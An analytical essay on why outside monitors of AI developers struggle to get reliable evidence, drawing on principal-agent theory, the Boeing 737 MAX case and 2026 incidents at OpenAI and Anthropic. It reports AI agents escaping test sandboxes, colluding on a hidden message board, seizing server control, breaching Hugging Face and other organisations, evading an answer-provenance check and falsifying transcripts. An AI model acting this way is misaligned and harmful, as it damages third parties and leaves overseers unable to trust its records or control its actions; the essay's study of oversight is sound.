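Even an evaluator the developer can't dismiss has to work mostly with material the developer produced. The developer usually writes the tests, decides what score counts as dangerous, stores the logs and chooses who may open them. In the theory of costly state verification, a lender who pays to check a borrower's accounts learns the truth, but a safety monitor could pay for a check and still get the wrong answer.

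### Three ways the evidence can fail

Suppose the homeowner asks her builder whether the bathroom wall will leak. He knows whether he sealed it, and she doesn't. He may also have supplied the damp meter she uses to check. And he may believe the wall is sound because nobody told him the sealant was faulty.

A monitor of an AI developer can face all of these problems at once. The developer knows its product better than she does, so it can leave out what it does not want her to hear. It controls the evidence, because it makes the tests, thresholds and logs she uses to judge it. It may also not know what its own system has done, so it could mislead her even if it disclosed everything it knew.

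Rewards and penalties work best when the problem is that the developer knows more than its monitors. A large enough fine may persuade managers to report a failed test they know about, but it can't make them report a breach nobody has noticed. If the developer controls the evidence, a reward for good results may just lead it to make the tests easier.

### Rewarding what can be measured

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) studies agents who have several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. For example, a school that pays teachers for their pupils' test scores may get higher scores but less teaching that encourages curiosity.

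Suppose a developer's safety team divides ten units of effort each year between running the tests in the company's published framework and searching for dangers that nobody has listed yet. A monitor can count the first kind of work but not the second. Suppose also that safety equals the smaller of the two amounts of effort, because one neglected danger is enough to cause an accident.

| How investors pay the team | Published tests | Search for unlisted dangers | Safety |
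|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bonus for each unit of testing | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A bonus twice as large | 10 | 0 | 0 |

On a fixed salary, the team has no financial reason to prefer either task, so it may as well split its effort evenly, as the monitor would like. With the bonus, it puts all ten units into the tests. Doubling the bonus doesn't help, because it gives the team no reason to move any effort back. The monitor would see twice as many tests as under the fixed salary and might conclude that the company had become safer.

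Holmström and Milgrom also worked out the best bonus for less extreme cases, in which the agent will do some of each task for a fixed wage. If the principal can measure only task 1, she should pay this much for each unit of it:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are how much she values a little more work on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and the amount of luck in the measurement is σ².

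The main result is in the top line, which is what the principal gains on task 1 less what she loses on task 2. When the bonus leads the agent to do one more unit of task 1, he does C₁₂/C₂₂ fewer units of task 2. If each extra unit of testing displaces one unit of searching, and the two are equally valuable, the best bonus is zero. If testing made the search easier, C₁₂ would be negative, and a bonus for testing would increase both activities.

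The fund's third clause rewards a measured task, since it releases each instalment once the company has run its published tests. It does less damage than a bonus for every test, because the reward stops at a fixed target. In the example, capping the reward at five units would leave the team free to spend the other five on searching. But the monitor would have to know that five was the right target, and managers might use the spare effort to make the model more capable.

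Holmström and Milgrom suggest dividing the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. A developer could give its testers targets and pay a separate team a fixed salary to look for unlisted dangers. Investors would still have to trust that the second team was looking.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows how all three failures can occur together, even under a powerful regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, delegates part of its monitoring to the manufacturers it monitors by authorising some of their employees to approve designs on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, overseen by an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff.

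By late 2016, Boeing's employees were responsible for approving most of the certification plans for its new 737 MAX, according to a 2020 review by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push its nose down without pilot input. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail much further. The software relied on a single sensor at a time.

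The inspector general found that Boeing gave the FAA no certification documents that explained the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had also withheld the result of a test in its own simulator. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had called the outcome "catastrophic". The assumption in federal guidelines was that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee also found that Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had several times failed to alert it to a possible safety problem.

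Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor readings repeatedly set off MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing knew more than the FAA, since it had seen the slow response in its simulator. It also controlled the evidence, because its employees wrote the safety assessment and other employees could approve it. But Boeing itself didn't fully understand the risk. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the several alarms that a faulty sensor would set off in the cockpit. Even an FAA official who read the whole assessment would therefore have got too optimistic a picture of how pilots would cope.

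In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf and allowed civil penalties for supervisors who interfere with these employees. It also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors. The FAA took back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX in 2019 and began returning some of these inspections to Boeing only in September 2025.

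These changes mostly deal with information that the company has but doesn't pass on. In 2024, an expert panel created by the same law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its authorised employees had given managers fewer chances to retaliate against them, but that managers could still do so through pay and layoff decisions.

### A benchmark with an undisclosed sponsor

A developer can gain some control over a test even when an outside body writes it. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for measuring AI models. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with no more than 2% for earlier models. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

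In January 2025 Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the funding until around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material. It also withheld the solutions to a separate set of 50 problems.

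The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI had probably used a more powerful internal version with more computing power, and that the two tests used different sets of problems, so the score doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers. But someone who read the announcement in December could not have known about the funding, the access or the differences between the versions.

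FrontierMath measures ability, so a developer wants a high score on it. On a test for dangerous abilities, the developer may want a low score, and it can get one without seeing the answers by giving the model too little time, leaving out useful tools, or asking the questions badly. A monitor who only guards against leaked answers would miss these methods.

### A model that rates its own maker's progress

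In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leads" is the fourth of five levels of automation above zero on Epoch AI's scale. It means that the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

Anthropic supplied the data for this figure and did the measurement itself. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records of July 2026, including messages between staff, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then examined how staff and models did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each kind was.

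It isn't clear whether Anthropic would want the number to be too high or too low, since a high figure might impress investors but worry regulators. Honest error is the more likely problem. If Claude tends to overlook the corrections people make to its work, the Claude model doing the rating may overlook them too.

Outsiders could check the ratings without rating all 15,000 tasks. If experts rated a random sample of 200, their estimate would usually fall within about six percentage points of the figure they would get from the full set. The outsiders would still depend on Anthropic for the records, and would learn nothing about work that left no trace in them. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic believes other developers could produce the same index from their own data, with outside validation.

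Anthropic's figures on supervision raise a similar problem. An automatic monitor checks what the company's AI agents are about to do. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in every 47,000. This could mean that the agents seldom try anything dangerous, or that the monitor misses much of what they try. In March, a METR exercise found previously unknown weaknesses in part of Anthropic's monitoring, which is a reason not to assume the first explanation. Mint reports that a second system, which reviews actions afterward, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people see about 50 of them. So even Anthropic's staff know most of what their agents do only through other AI systems.

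A developer could also choose which measure to advertise. In the sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research, but about 12% of the portion used for research carried out by AI. Both figures may be accurate. According to IT之家, Anthropic itself cautioned that the share is a poor measure of total effort, because safety research often needs less computing power than training a model.

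### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began with a safety test in which OpenAI measured how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI ran the models as agents in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to learn how OpenAI would score the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail what the company's staff had seen by the time it was written.

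| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training left each other messages on an internal server and used it to reach the internet | One team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm | Responders traced it to a cyber test and found a message board, but on-call staff advised that OpenAI need not stop the test |
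| 5 July | The server had failed the night before | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on a rebuilt server | The leaders in charge of incidents had not grasped that there was a message board or why it mattered |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet detected the attack |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown party | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
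| 19–20 July | Another alarm led OpenAI to investigate | Staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and realised that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI told the public five days later, on 21 July, that its models were involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the technical report as showing that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote, more mildly, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

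OpenAI knew more than investors did, but asking whether "OpenAI" knew is misleading because that knowledge was spread among its staff. The leaders with the authority to stop the tests lacked an important part of it. If an investor had asked them on 7 July whether agents had been communicating with each other in secret, they might truthfully have said that they weren't aware of it. An investor who could speak to the responders of 27 June would have heard a different answer.

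The test also worked differently than OpenAI intended, so OpenAI was relying on a test it didn't fully understand. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs in it are impossible to break into in the required way. The agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. They also went to great lengths to evade a check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not switched that check on.

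OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may well be right, but OpenAI made it after the event, and no outsider has published a check of it.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Much of the independent evidence comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of these agents had taken part in the attack.

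The investigators had more access than outsiders usually get. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and supplied more data when the investigators found gaps. They also spoke at length with nine researchers. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

OpenAI still controlled much of the evidence. It set the dates the investigation covered, agreed a list of seven questions, and could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR said the text pointed out every removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's data, and they could not question the internal model responsible for most of the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it. The agreed scope excluded whether safeguards had worked, how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned repairs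 would be enough.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that matched signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first. METR then picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. It concluded that its collection included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. A monitor who depends on a developer for records can use the same technique, taking a sample from one source and checking how much of it appears in another.

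AI agents had altered parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection, so that they misrepresented what had happened. METR found only small, obvious trials of this method, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden tampering. In the usual theory of hidden action, the monitored party can falsify its own records, but here OpenAI's system had falsified them without OpenAI's knowledge.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. This OpenAI model had taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. METR found that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR didn't catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

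METR also acknowledged that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by the concern that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It stood by its conclusions.

The investigation is strong evidence about what the agents did, but outsiders still rely on OpenAI for what its managers knew and whether they should have acted sooner. METR had earlier called for investigations that would also trace misbehaviour to its origins in training and assess whether the planned fixes would work. Such investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

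### What Anthropic found when it looked

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The breaches affected three organisations, and the earliest occurred in April.

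Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and believed this itself. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment, and neither company realised. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

If an investor had asked Anthropic in June whether its models had ever attacked a real company, Anthropic could honestly have said that it knew of no such case. The fund's notice clause, which gives a developer three days to report an escape from a sandbox, would have produced no notice of the April breach until late July. The information was in Anthropic's records, but nobody had looked for it, so Anthropic would not have been hiding anything and a penalty for doing so would not have helped.

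Anthropic also drew the comparison with OpenAI itself, emphasising that its own models had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had broken through a barrier. It judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The distinction seems reasonable, but one of Anthropic's models continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

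### Testing the remedies

A monitor could respond in several ways, and each leaves at least one of the three failures largely in place.

| Remedy | Superior knowledge | Control of the evidence | The developer's ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests held by the monitor | Remains | Reduced for tests, but not for logs | Slightly reduced |
| Records kept by a third party | Remains | Reduced for logs, but not for tests | Remains until someone searches them |
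| Resident evaluators | Reduced | Remains unless they can collect their own data | Slightly reduced |
| Protected staff reports | Reduced | Mostly remains | Remains |
| Unannounced checks | Remains | Reduced | Mostly remains |

#### Tests held by the monitor

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria, not just confirm results on tests that the developer picked. If a monitor keeps her questions secret, the developer can't train a model on them. She also needs enough questions, because a model that solves 20% of such problems on average might easily score anywhere from 10% to 30% on a set of 50. A secret set that small would reveal a large exaggeration by the developer but not a modest one.

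The developer still knows which models exist and can submit a tamer one. If the test runs on the developer's computers, the developer may also see the questions, so the monitor would need new questions each time. New tests can reveal dangers that the developer didn't know about, but Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so some dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

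#### Records kept by a third party

A developer could send copies of its logs to an outside body as its systems write them. Neither managers nor AI agents could then edit the copies, and investigators could later check what the company had recorded on a given day. Hugging Face's records served a similar purpose. They contained the same stolen credentials that OpenAI had found and the name of one of OpenAI's servers, which helped connect the two investigations.

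An outside copy of a developer's records will repeat any errors in the original. When agents made a transcript show a false result, the outside body would have received the same false result. The archive would also contain trade secrets and details of security weaknesses, which would make it attractive to thieves. Anthropic's experience suggests that safe storage isn't enough, because its records of the April breach were intact for three months before anyone checked them for signs of a breach.

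#### Resident evaluators

People who work inside the company can ask an engineer why a test is on the list and what isn't on it. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees'. At OpenAI, a resident who had heard about both the message board in May and the alarm in June might have connected them. But OpenAI's employees had the same opportunity, so we can't be confident that a resident would have.

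Residents also have limited time. Ten people each reading 20 transcripts per working day would get through 1,000 a week, or 1% of those that Anthropic's system flags. They would have to rely on AI to choose which ones to read, and if the developer supplied that AI, the developer would still control much of the evidence. Investors could pay for another company's model, but the developer might refuse to let a rival's system read its files.

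#### Protected staff reports

At Boeing, some people who knew about problems feared their managers or shared the managers' priorities. A confidential line to the monitor and a legal ban on retaliation make it easier for such people to report problems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

This is probably the cheapest way to reduce the developer's advantage in knowledge. An employee can also warn the monitor that a test is too easy or a log is incomplete, though her warning can't substitute for a good test or a complete log. But people report only what they recognise as a problem. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the test could continue knew of no wrongdoing to report. Staff at Anthropic had nothing to report in June because none of them knew of the problem.

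#### Unannounced checks

Random inspection can solve the problem of the safety team with ten units of effort. Suppose the monitor learns to measure the search for unlisted dangers as well, but can inspect only one of the two tasks each year. She picks it at random after the team has done its work, and fines the company if the team spent fewer than five units on it. An even split always passes and any other split fails half the time, so the team has a clear reason to spend five units on each task. A bonus for each unit spent on the inspected task would not give the team that reason, because ten units on one task would earn the same on average as five on each. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer similarly found, in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), that a principal can benefit from keeping an agent uncertain about which task will count, particularly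 when the principal needs both tasks done.

Surprise visits also give the developer less time to tidy its records, but they are a poor way to find rare events. If an inspector had picked 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs at random, she would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six breaches. She would have needed to pick about 15,400 for a 50% chance. The developer also still knows more than the inspector, who can't ask to see a model she has never heard of.

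#### Searching after someone else's accident

Anthropic found its breaches by searching every relevant run for one kind of event, which it knew to look for because OpenAI had just described a similar one. Brundage and colleagues recommend a new review after serious incidents. A monitor could extend this to incidents at other companies. The fund could add a clause requiring the developer, within 30 days of a serious failure at any rival, to search its own records for the same kind of failure and let the fund's experts repeat part of the search.

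This is the best available response to a developer's ignorance, and a monitor that works with several developers is well placed to ask for it. It depends on companies disclosing their accidents promptly and in enough detail for others to learn from them. It also can't find a kind of failure that nobody has noticed.
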